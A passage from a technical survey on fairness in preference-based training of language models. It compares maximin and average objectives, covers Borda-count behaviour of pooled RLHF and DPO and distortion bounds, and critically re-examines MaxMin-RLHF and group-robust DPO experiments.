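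Each group's weight in the average may come from its share of the users, the annotators or the test set, and these shares seldom match. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant raises a low-income student's satisfaction by 10 points and lowers everyone else's by 1 point. If 20% of the students have low incomes, mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points. But if only 5% of the annotators have low incomes, and the developer weights the groups by their share of annotators, the average appears to fall by 0.45 points.

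The six groups in the coffee study overlap. They include the whole population as well as groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. An average over these groups counts some people several times, so a population average has to be computed from individuals.

### Pooled training is not the average optimum

Most experiments compare the maximin policy with a baseline that is easier to obtain than the policy with the highest possible average. The baseline is either a policy trained on a pooled reward model, as in the MaxMin-RLHF tables, or one trained by ordinary DPO, and neither necessarily maximises the average. In the first section's example, a pooled model ignored a good compromise, and theorists have since worked out what such a model does instead.

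Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating another response in the comparison set, so a strong preference counts for little more than a mild one. In the admissions example, 80% of students prefer not to hear about the grant, so leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although mentioning it has the higher average utility.

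The two rankings agree if people's tastes vary around each response's average independently and in the same way for every response. This condition fails when some responses divide people and others don't, as with a detailed answer that half the users love and a compromise that everyone finds acceptable. In such cases, average and maximin are also likely to differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons between every pair of responses cannot always reveal which has the higher average utility.

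*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and co-authors that qualifies the Borda result. When a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF follows majority choices, so a response that beats every other by a majority comes first. Pooled training would still not be a valid baseline, because most students in the admissions example prefer the response with the lower average utility.

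Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO also orders responses by Borda count, and they show that its ranking can therefore depend heavily on which responses the developer included. In one of their examples, three responses have average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4 across two equally large groups. DPO correctly ranks the second response first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but it puts the first response on top when the third makes up 4%. They find similar behaviour in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car. The top answer by Borda count is only the second or third choice among Republicans, Democrats and the remaining respondents, and a modest change in the mix of alternatives replaces it with another.

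Another of their examples shows how a pooled baseline can hide the price of fairness altogether. Three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so DPO ranks it first. Maximin also chooses it, because it is the only one that gives the third group anything. Ignoring the KL penalty, the two policies are therefore identical, and comparing them would give a price of fairness of zero. But the best average satisfaction is 1.33, so the true price is 25%.

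A pooled policy cannot have a higher average than the best policy. If training finds the true optimum under each objective, using the pooled policy as the baseline can therefore only understate the price, and sometimes makes it look negative. An average win rate biases the evaluation in the same way, because it also ignores the size of each win. In the example, the medium summary would score slightly better than the others against a random opponent.

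### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this shortfall distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method actually delivers, in the worst case over all populations. Both policies must stay within the same KL distance of the reference model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers response $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a higher $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. If each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

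$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons can't be used to find the best response. With $\kappa=5$, about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special response, while the majority picks the alternative only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. Every comparison therefore splits 50:50, so no method can identify the special response from this data, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08.

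Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting a reward model, achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues first show that, for any two policies, the win rate of $x$ over $y$ obeys

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\kappa\big(L\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility, $L=1/4$ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\kappa$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the best average, so the left side cannot be negative. The best average is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's average, and $L/\ell$ is the limit above.

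Pooled training can do worse. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues bound its distortion by the square of the same expression. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives a bound of twice the expression, which is tighter when $\kappa$ is above about 4. The table converts these bounds into losses of average utility, using the lower of the two for pooled training.

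| $\kappa$ | How often users choose a perfect response over a worthless one | Worst-case loss that no method can rule out | Upper limit for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 23.8% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.5% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

With a KL limit, the loss under RLHF can become far worse, with distortion growing exponentially in $\kappa$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, one of three responses is popular and dominates the comparison data, but the reference model hardly ever produces it. The reward model learns mostly from comparisons with that response and ranks the other two in the wrong order. The KL limit then forces the policy to choose between those two.

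*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, replies that RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner after all. It analyses a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before training the policy. As Brodkey and colleagues summarise the result, distortion then grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, provided that both responses in every comparison come from the reference model and the data is unlimited. Haghtalab co-wrote both it and the paper it answers, and the two are consistent because the exponential loss arises only when the comparison data differs greatly from what the reference model writes. A pooled baseline is therefore safer when developers sample responses from the model they are about to train, though it is still not the average optimum.

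All of these are worst cases over populations, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller. In the main coffee experiment, the simulated choices followed the ratings perfectly, so $\kappa$ was infinite and the theory put no limit on the loss. The ratio of 1.28 for the worst-off group came from Nash learning under those conditions. However, Brodkey and colleagues did not test an ordinary reward model, and a prompt has far more possible answers than the four coffees in the experiment.

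Most maximin experiments could use a better baseline, because maximin training already needs a separate reward function for each group. The experimenter can average those functions with stated weights and train one more policy on the result. Comparing that policy with the maximin one isolates the effect of changing the objective, whereas a comparison with a pooled baseline also changes the reward model. If members of a group disagree, the group's reward function is still a Borda-style compromise, but both policies share that error.

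### How many prompts are enough?

A win rate of 50% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, from $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/50}$. Its 95% interval runs from 36% to 64%. The difference between two models, each tested on its own 50 prompts, has a standard error of 10 points. The true difference must be about 28 points for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

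To detect a 2-point difference near 50% with the same 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.25}{0.02^2}=9{,}800$$

independent prompts. A 5-point difference needs about 1,570 and a 10-point difference about 390. These numbers apply to every group whose score the study wants to compare, so five groups need five times as many.

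Testing both models on the same prompts makes a difference between them easier to detect, because prompts on which both win or both lose add no noise to that difference. If the judge's verdict on the two models differs for 20% of prompts, about 3,900 shared prompts are enough to detect a 2-point difference. If it differs for 10%, about 2,000 are enough.

Noise also tends to make the worst-off group's measured score too low. Suppose two groups each have a true win rate of 50%, and a study tests 50 prompts per group. The lower of the two measured scores will be about 46% on average. With five groups, the lowest will be about 42%. If the researchers pick the lowest-scoring group under the average model and then test the maximin model on fresh prompts, that group will seem to gain 4 to 8 points even if the models are identical. They can avoid this by using one set of prompts to find the worst-off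 group and another to measure its gain.

Training also adds noise, because two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different models. An interval calculated from prompts alone leaves that variation out. Brodkey and colleagues ran each method with 50 seeds on every split of their data and compared methods on the same split and seed. Their own method, which uses group membership, reduced the worst group's ratio by 0.202 relative to Nash learning (95% interval 0.151 to 0.253). Fifty runs take little compute when the choice is between four coffees. Even three may take a lot for a language model, but one run per objective is not enough to tell whether a 2-point loss comes from the objective or the seed.

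### What a study should report

At a minimum, a study of the price of fairness should train policies for both objectives on the same group rewards and compare them at the same KL distance from the reference model. The same penalty strength can produce different distances, but the experimenter can train each objective at several strengths and compare policies whose distances match. This works because a policy that maximises an objective minus the KL penalty also maximises that objective among all policies no further from the reference model.

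The study should report every group's score under both policies and the reference model, along with the equal-weighted and population-weighted averages. Each difference needs an uncertainty interval that reflects variation across prompts and, where the budget allows, across repeated training runs.

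## Why did MaxMin-RLHF appear to help the minority at almost no cost?

Chakraborty and colleagues, who introduced MaxMin-RLHF, compared it with ordinary pooled training on three datasets, each with two groups of simulated annotators. On the first dataset, the smaller group's win rate was 16.0 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under the pooled model that served the larger group best, and the larger group's was 0.28 points lower. By the same comparison, the smaller group gained 4.28 and 8.89 points on the other two datasets, while the larger group lost 1.05 and 0.28.

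The experiment could not measure the price of fairness, because the team trained no model to maximise the average of the groups' rewards. If these losses were that price, there would be little reason not to train for the worst-off group. The test also used only 50 prompts, and the two groups agreed more often than their descriptions suggest. The paper's case against pooled training is stronger than its evidence that maximin lowers average satisfaction only slightly.

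### What the theorem proves

Suppose that 80% of annotators choose one response over another 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 30% of the time. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices learns the overall rate of 78%, which is 12 points from the larger group's rate but 48 points from the smaller group's.

In general, if group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons and the two groups' preferences are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart (0.6 here), the pooled preferences are $(1-\eta_u)\,\varepsilon$ away from group $u$'s. Chakraborty and colleagues measure distance by total variation, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the groups' choice probabilities. With more than two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which group $u$'s distance from some group $j$ exceeds every other group's distance from $j$.

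They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, with weights $\phi$ and a feature vector no longer than $D$. If $\phi^*$ are the pooled weights and $\phi_u^*$ the group's own, their first lemma states that

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The theorem extends this to the policy. It gives a lower bound on group $u$'s alignment gap, its shortfall from a policy trained for it alone, here calculated after the KL penalty:

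$$\text{Gap}_u\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ and $L$ are constants that depend on the features and the policies. The bound rises as the groups' preferences move apart and as group $u$'s share of the data shrinks.

The published bound is larger than the proof supports. The proof shows that the gap is at least a multiple of $\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|^2$, but the last line applies the lemma without squaring $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$. For the smaller group in the example, this product is 0.48 and its square is 0.23, so the published bound is about twice what it should be.

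The slip matters little, because the gap also has an exact formula. If $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for group $u$ alone, the closed-form solution in the first section gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\text{Gap}_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*\big).$$

A group therefore has a gap whenever the policy differs from the one trained for that group alone. This applies to both the maximin policy and the pooled one. Suppose that two groups each value their own favourite response at 1 and the other group's at 0, that the reference model gives both responses equally often, and that $\beta=0.5$. A policy trained for one group gives that group's favourite 88% of the time, and the group gets 0.72 after the penalty. The maximin policy gives both responses equally often, so each group gets 0.5 and has a gap of 0.22.

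*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of RLHF, describes the theorem as a motivation for proposals such as MaxMin-RLHF. The theorem supports learning a separate reward for each group. But it gives no reason to maximize the lowest reward rather than the average, because both objectives produce a single policy, and no single policy can be ideal for groups that disagree.

### How the algorithm works

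Preference data often don't record which group an annotator belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF has to infer it. The developer chooses the number of groups and then runs expectation-maximisation, starting with one reward model per group. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model under which their choices are most probable, then refits each model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. It repeats both steps until the models converge.

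Policy training uses the finished reward models. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's average reward for every group. It then makes one PPO update, with the usual KL penalty, to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average. If another group becomes the worst-off, the next update targets that group instead.

The algorithm compares raw scores, although each reward model has an arbitrary zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out what can go wrong. If one group's model gives every response a lower score than the other models do, that group always looks worst-off and training largely ignores the rest. They correct this by subtracting

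$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r_u(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

from each group's reward. This quantity is constant for a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response the group prefers. After the subtraction, group $u$'s reward minus the KL penalty equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_u^*)$, so a maximin policy minimises the largest alignment gap. The correction fixes the zero but not the scale.

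### Short, positive film reviews

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews from IMDb. The larger group, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the smaller group, with 20%, preferred short ones. Chakraborty and colleagues generated these preferences automatically, using a sentiment classifier for the larger group and a length comparison for the smaller one.

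A policy trained on the pooled data wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the smaller group wanted. The MaxMin-RLHF policy wrote reviews that were positive and short. This is good evidence that pooled training can fail to satisfy a preference held by a fifth of annotators, even when satisfying it would make the others only slightly worse off.

The result is much weaker evidence about groups whose preferences really conflict. The larger group was almost indifferent to length and the smaller one to sentiment, so a short, positive review could please both. That is a very good compromise, and a policy that maximised the average of the two rewards might have found it too.

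### The win rates

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each group had 40 simulated users who followed the same instruction, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The first dataset paired users who wanted answers an elementary school pupil could easily understand with users who wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The second dataset paired users who wanted concise answers with users who wanted very informative ones, and the third paired users who wanted friendly, witty answers with users who wanted unfriendly ones.

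For MaxMin-RLHF, the team trained on equal numbers of users from both groups. The clustering algorithm sorted every user correctly after four iterations, a fairly easy task because each user followed one of two fixed instructions. The baselines were trained with a single pooled reward on data where the ratio of the first group to the second was 1:1, 2:1, 6:1 or 10:1. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

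| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

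At 10:1, the smaller group preferred the original model to the trained one on all three datasets, so preference training had apparently made the model worse for them. The trained model's win rate with this group was 7 to 8 points lower than at 1:1, and on two of the datasets it fell with each increase in the ratio.

### Pooled training did fail the smaller group

The problem starts in the pooled reward models, as their accuracy shows. Chakraborty and colleagues used the dataset of simple and expert answers to test how often these models picked the response that a user preferred. The overall accuracy they report is the unweighted mean of the two groups' scores, while the last column below weights each group by its size.

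| Ratio of users | Larger group | Smaller group | Equal-weighted | Population-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

As the data become more skewed, the equal-weighted accuracy falls from 0.686 to 0.568, but the population-weighted accuracy is 0.689 at 10:1, slightly higher than at the start. The reward model is about as accurate as before for the average user, while for the smaller group it is less accurate than chance.

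Most of the damage occurs as the ratio of the larger group to the smaller rises from 1:1 to 2:1. When the groups disagree about a pair of responses, a pooled model reduces its error by predicting the larger group's preference, and a two-thirds share is enough for that to happen.

Policy training can then magnify the difference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude when subpopulations disagree. For example, if 80% of annotators always choose A over B and the rest always choose B, the pooled reward gap is $\log 4$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that produces both equally often, the closed-form optimal policy produces A $4^{10}$ times as often as B, or about a million to one.

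A developer with skewed data therefore has good reason to learn separate reward models, but still has to decide whether to maximise the lowest reward or the average.

### What else changed between the models

MaxMin-RLHF differs from the 10:1 baseline in three ways. Its training data are balanced rather than skewed, it uses two reward models instead of one, and its objective is maximin. Any of these could help the smaller group. If the 10:1 dataset also had 60 training users, only five or six came from the smaller group, whereas MaxMin-RLHF learned that group's reward from 30.

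The 1:1 baseline is fairer because it was trained on the same balance of users. The headline comparison, with the pooled model that served the larger group best, uses the 2:1 baseline on the first two datasets and the 6:1 baseline on the third. Replacing it with the 1:1 baseline gives quite different results:

| Dataset | Larger group, against its best baseline | Smaller group, same baseline | Larger group, against 1:1 | Smaller group, against 1:1 |
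|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert | −0.28 | +16.00 | +1.50 | +8.03 |
| Concise or informative | −1.05 | +4.28 | +0.77 | +2.00 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | −0.28 | +8.89 | +1.93 | +2.94 |

The smaller group's advantage shrinks by half or more, but the larger group's small loss becomes a small gain. MaxMin-RLHF now does better for both groups on every dataset, and its equal-weighted average is higher by 4.8, 1.4 and 2.4 points. Taken literally, these results imply a negative price of fairness, so either the 1:1 model did not maximize the average or the differences are noise.

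Pooling the preferences of two equal groups could explain why the 1:1 model falls short. When the groups disagree about a pair of responses, their votes cancel and the reward model learns that the two are about equally good, so it can learn little beyond what the groups have in common. Two separate reward models keep the information about what each group likes, and any objective that uses both could benefit.

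The team could have tested this by training one more policy on the average of the two learned rewards, the baseline proposed in the previous section. If that policy had matched MaxMin-RLHF for both groups, the benefit would have come from the separate reward models. If it had served the larger group much better and the smaller one much worse, the difference would have shown how much the larger group loses under maximin.

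### Are the differences larger than the noise?

Chakraborty and colleagues give no error bars. With 50 independent prompts, the standard error is about 7 points for one win rate and 10 points for the difference between two, as calculated in the previous section. Even the 16-point gain is therefore uncertain, and the losses of 0.28 and 1.05 points are consistent with no loss or a loss of several points. Some printed win rates aren't multiples of 1%, so they may not be based on exactly 50 judgements.

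The noise may be smaller, since the models answered the same prompts. Across the four pooled baselines, the larger group's win rate varies by only 2.5 to 3.4 points on each dataset, whereas four independent scores with a standard error of 7 points would typically span about 14. But the group that wanted expert answers did 4 points better at 6:1 than at 2:1, even though its share of the data was smaller at 6:1, so errors of a few points seem likely.

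If a difference between two models has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, the 16-point and 8.89-point gains are probably real, and so is the 8-point gain over the 1:1 baseline on the first dataset. The other two gains over that baseline, of 2.00 and 2.94 points, are doubtful, as are all the changes for the larger group.

Averaged over the datasets, the smaller group's win rate is 11.8 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 10:1 baseline. The standard error of this average is about 6 points, even with the larger estimate of noise, if the datasets are treated as independent. The average gain over the 1:1 baseline is only 4.3 points for the smaller group and 1.4 for the larger one. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that skewed pooled training harms a minority than to any estimate of how much maximin harms the majority.

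### How much did the groups disagree?

The two groups of simulated users agreed on many pairs of responses, even though their instructions read like opposites. When two groups disagree about a pair, a single reward model is right for exactly one of them, so if they disagreed about every pair, its accuracies for the two groups would add up to 1. At a 1:1 ratio they add up to 1.372, so the groups must have agreed on at least 37% of pairs, assuming that both judged similar pairs and ignoring sampling error. These figures come from the dataset of simple and expert answers, where one might expect hardly any agreement. Perhaps GPT-4 often picked the better-written or more accurate answer regardless of which user it was simulating.

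The win rates also show that there was room to improve the answers for everyone, which makes a small loss for the larger group less surprising. If two groups disagreed completely about the same responses, their win rates would add up to 100%. Under MaxMin-RLHF they add up to 117.5%, 110.5% and 113.3%, and every group preferred the trained model to the original.

The second argument depends on both groups having judged the same responses. The instructions given to the simulated users begin with "Generate/Choose", which suggests that the models may also have been given them when writing the responses. If so, each group judged answers written to its own instruction, and the results provide little evidence of how much either group loses in a compromise.

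### What later tests found

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different shares of minority data. The minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell with its share of the data, and the method needed a share of roughly 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. The original experiment used exactly 20%. The score probably fell because MaxMin-RLHF learns a group's reward only from that group's comparisons, so the error depends on the number of those comparisons, not the size of the whole dataset.

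A second version of the task allows a more precise diagnosis. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. Mukherjee and colleagues trained maximin policies on learned rewards and on the true scores:

| Rewards used in training | Minority score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 1% minority | 0.590 | 0.445 |
| Learned, 5% minority | 0.628 | 0.567 |
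| Learned, 10% minority | 0.647 | 0.592 |
| Learned, 20% minority | 0.673 | 0.523 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.848 |

At a 20% share, errors in the learned rewards lowered the minority's score by 0.135 and the majority's by 0.325. Both maximin policies had the same objective, so the loss cannot be due to fairness. Anyone comparing the learned-reward policy with a well-trained average policy could easily blame maximin for it. The high scores in the last row also show that these groups, like those in the original film-review task, wanted largely compatible things.

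Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the groups' reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons. With a 20% minority share, this raised the scores to 0.725 and 0.750. On school maths problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step ones, the shared layer more than doubled the minority's score at a 5% share, from 0.137 to 0.288. At 15% and 20%, however, the original MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority a higher score. It also gave the minority a higher score with 1% of the data than with 5%, which suggests that results vary between training runs by far more than the printed margins of 0.002 to 0.003.

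In one dialogue task from the same paper, maximin protects the majority. The minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness, and the majority had the lower average reward in every experiment. A group's size does not determine whether it is worst-off, particularly when the groups' scores come from different reward models.

Wang and colleagues ran the film-review task on a newer model, LLaMA 3.2-3B. Pooled training again satisfied one preference at the expense of the other, but this time it neglected positive sentiment instead of brevity. Their larger test used Qwen 2.5-7B and replaced the groups of people with three aims for an assistant's answers. It compared MaxMin-RLHF with Reward Soups, which merges separately trained models, here with equal weights. The win rates are against the reference model, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

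| KL penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.1$ | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 51.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF had a slightly lower minimum than equal-weight merging at the weaker penalty and a clearly lower one at the stronger penalty. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for groups that keep their preference data separate. On one of its measures, the worst-served group scored about 0.28 with training on the lowest reward, compared with 0.31 under a rule that adapts the groups' weights.

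If training and evaluation use the same rewards, a true maximin optimum cannot have a lower minimum than another policy at the same KL distance. These results therefore suggest inaccurate reward models, incomplete training or a mismatch between the rewards and the judge. In the Qwen test, MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models while the team trained its single-aim models with DPO, so the two methods learned from different sources. Mukherjee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also each tested MaxMin-RLHF as a rival to their own method, and neither team trained a policy on the average of the rewards its maximin policy used.

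## Why can the loss vanish when the model knows which group it is answering?

When the model doesn't know which group a user belongs to, everyone gets the same mixture of responses, so one group's gain is another's loss. In the opening example, where 70% of users liked long answers and the rest liked short ones, the price of fairness was 28.6% when no response was a good compromise. If every prompt includes the user's group, the model can give long answers to the larger group and short ones to the smaller, so every user has a utility of 1. No policy can achieve a higher average or serve the worst-off group better, so the price of fairness is zero.

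A model that gets such a note is group-conditioned, while a group-blind model sees only the question. With these two responses, the note enlarges the utility set from the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the whole square, including the corner (1, 1), which is best under both objectives.

The best average also rises, from 0.7 to 1, so a fair experiment has to give the note to both models. If only the maximin model gets it, maximin will seem to raise average satisfaction by 43%.

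*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) develops a maximin method for group-conditioned models, and one of its lemmas extends this example to any set of rewards. The lemma implies that any loss remaining in such a model comes from the difficulty of learning several groups' preferences at once, and the paper's experiments are best interpreted as showing the effects of that difficulty.

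### A game between the policy and the group weights

The method, group-robust preference optimization, starts from DPO. (The paper shortens the name to GRPO, which usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm.) Ramesh and colleagues attach the group's name or number to each prompt $x$ and write the result as $x_g$. Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the average DPO loss on the comparisons from group $g$. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the whole dataset, so a group with more comparisons has more influence. The robust version minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

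$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\,L_g(\pi)\;=\;\min_\pi\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g\alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ on the right are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted mean is largest when all the weight is on its largest term. Training then becomes a game in which one player adjusts the policy to lower the weighted loss, and the other moves weight towards the groups with the highest losses to raise it.

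At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison at random from the full dataset of $N$ comparisons. Suppose that it comes from group $g$, which supplied $N_g$ of them, and that the current policy's loss on it is $\ell$. The algorithm first updates that group's weight,

$$\alpha_g\;\leftarrow\;\alpha_g\,\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right),$$

and then divides all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1. Here $\eta$ is a step size. Finally, it takes an ordinary DPO gradient step on the comparison, multiplied by the new $\alpha_g$ and by $N/N_g$. This ratio makes up for differences in size. A group with a fifth of the data comes up in one draw out of five, but each of its losses counts five times as much.

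Suppose two groups of equal size both start with a weight of 0.5, and let $\eta=0.5$. The algorithm draws a comparison with a loss of 0.4 from the first group, then one with a loss of 0.8 from the second. The weights become 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed at these levels, ten draws from each group would raise the second group's weight to 0.98. In practice, the growing weight shifts training toward the second group, which should lower its loss and slow the change in weights.

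Ramesh and colleagues adapted this scheme from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. MaxMin-RLHF similarly trains only on the group with the lowest reward, so adjusting the weights gradually might have helped there too.

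If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. DPO meets this condition when the developer trains only the last layer of the network and the reference model gives every response the same probability. The guarantee does not cover training all the layers, as Ramesh and colleagues do in their language-model experiment. It also weakens when one group supplies very little of the data.

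A group can have a high loss even when the model serves it well. In the section on measurement, the careful annotators pick the better response 98% of the time and the hurried ones 73%. Even a policy that matches these rates exactly has a DPO loss of 0.09 for the careful group and 0.58 for the hurried one, while a policy identical to the reference model has a loss of 0.69 for both. The hurried group will therefore end up with nearly all the weight, although training can do little more for it, and the careful group may lose out.

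### Why the ordinary optimum is also fair

Lemma 4 in the preprint concerns the step after reward learning, in which the developer looks for the best policy for a given set of rewards. Let a group's value be its average reward minus the KL penalty on its own prompts. As the previous section showed, this value falls short of its maximum by $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, the closed-form best policy for that group's reward.

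A group-blind policy cannot remove this shortfall for groups that disagree, but a group-conditioned policy can choose $\pi(\cdot\mid x_g)$ separately for each group. If nothing else restricts it, it can match $\pi^*$ everywhere and give every group its maximum at once, however strongly the groups disagree. That policy maximises both the lowest value and the average under any weights, whether they count groups or people.

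In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ramesh and colleagues point out that a "naive application of group robustness" to the policy step therefore brings no benefit. They instead apply maximin to the loss on the comparison data. But the same argument applies to this loss if the policy is fully flexible and the data is unlimited. Each group's loss depends only on how the policy answers that group's prompts, so the developer could minimise each loss separately, and the resulting policy would minimise both the mean and the maximum loss.

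Average satisfaction and the satisfaction of the worst-off group can conflict only if something stops the model from fitting every group. The model may have too few parameters, or they may be arranged so that a change that helps one group harms another. A group may have supplied too few comparisons to show what it prefers. Training may also stop early or settle on a poor solution. These limits can produce a price of fairness even when the groups agree completely about what a good response is.

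The lemma presents $\pi^*$ as the optimal policy, but maximin usually has other solutions. Suppose the highest possible utilities are 2 for one group and 1 for another of equal size. Any policy that gives the second group 1 and the first at least 1 is then a maximin solution, so the average could fall from 1.5 to 1 without helping anyone. The stricter rule used by Bertsimas and colleagues, which then maximizes the second-lowest utility, rules this out.

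In the lemma, each group's penalty also depends only on how far the model moves from the reference model for that group. If the developer instead limits the average distance over all prompts, the groups share that limit. Maximin may then move the model further from the reference model for the worst-off group and less far for the others, which can lower the average reward. In that case, even a perfectly flexible group-conditioned model could have a positive price of fairness.

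### Two simulated groups with the same taste

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated problem with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons, repeated with 20 random seeds. The groups differed in size (80% and 20% of the data), in the kind of comparisons they supplied, or in both. When the comparisons differed, one group compared each response with the least similar one and the other group compared it with the most similar one, which made the second group's preferences harder to learn.

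They compared robust versions of DPO and IPO with the ordinary versions. IPO, or identity preference optimization, replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that penalizes deviation from a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They also tested importance sampling, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size so that every group counts equally. Because this is the average objective, it is a better baseline than ordinary training for measuring how much robust training lowers average satisfaction.

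In the main tests, the robust methods had a lower worst-group loss and a smaller worst-group reward error than the alternatives. Reward error is how much true reward a group loses when the model picks a response other than that group's best one. The robust methods had a smaller advantage over importance sampling when the groups differed only in size, because importance sampling already corrects for size by weighting the groups equally. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, importance sampling made no difference.

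The definitions of the rewards show where the difficulty came from. Both groups give every response exactly the same reward, although their weights suggest opposite tastes. Each group's reward is a sum of four features, each multiplied by its own weight. The weights are 1, 3, 1 and 3 for the first group and 3, 1, 3 and 1 for the second, but the features are also swapped in the second group, so the two sums are identical.

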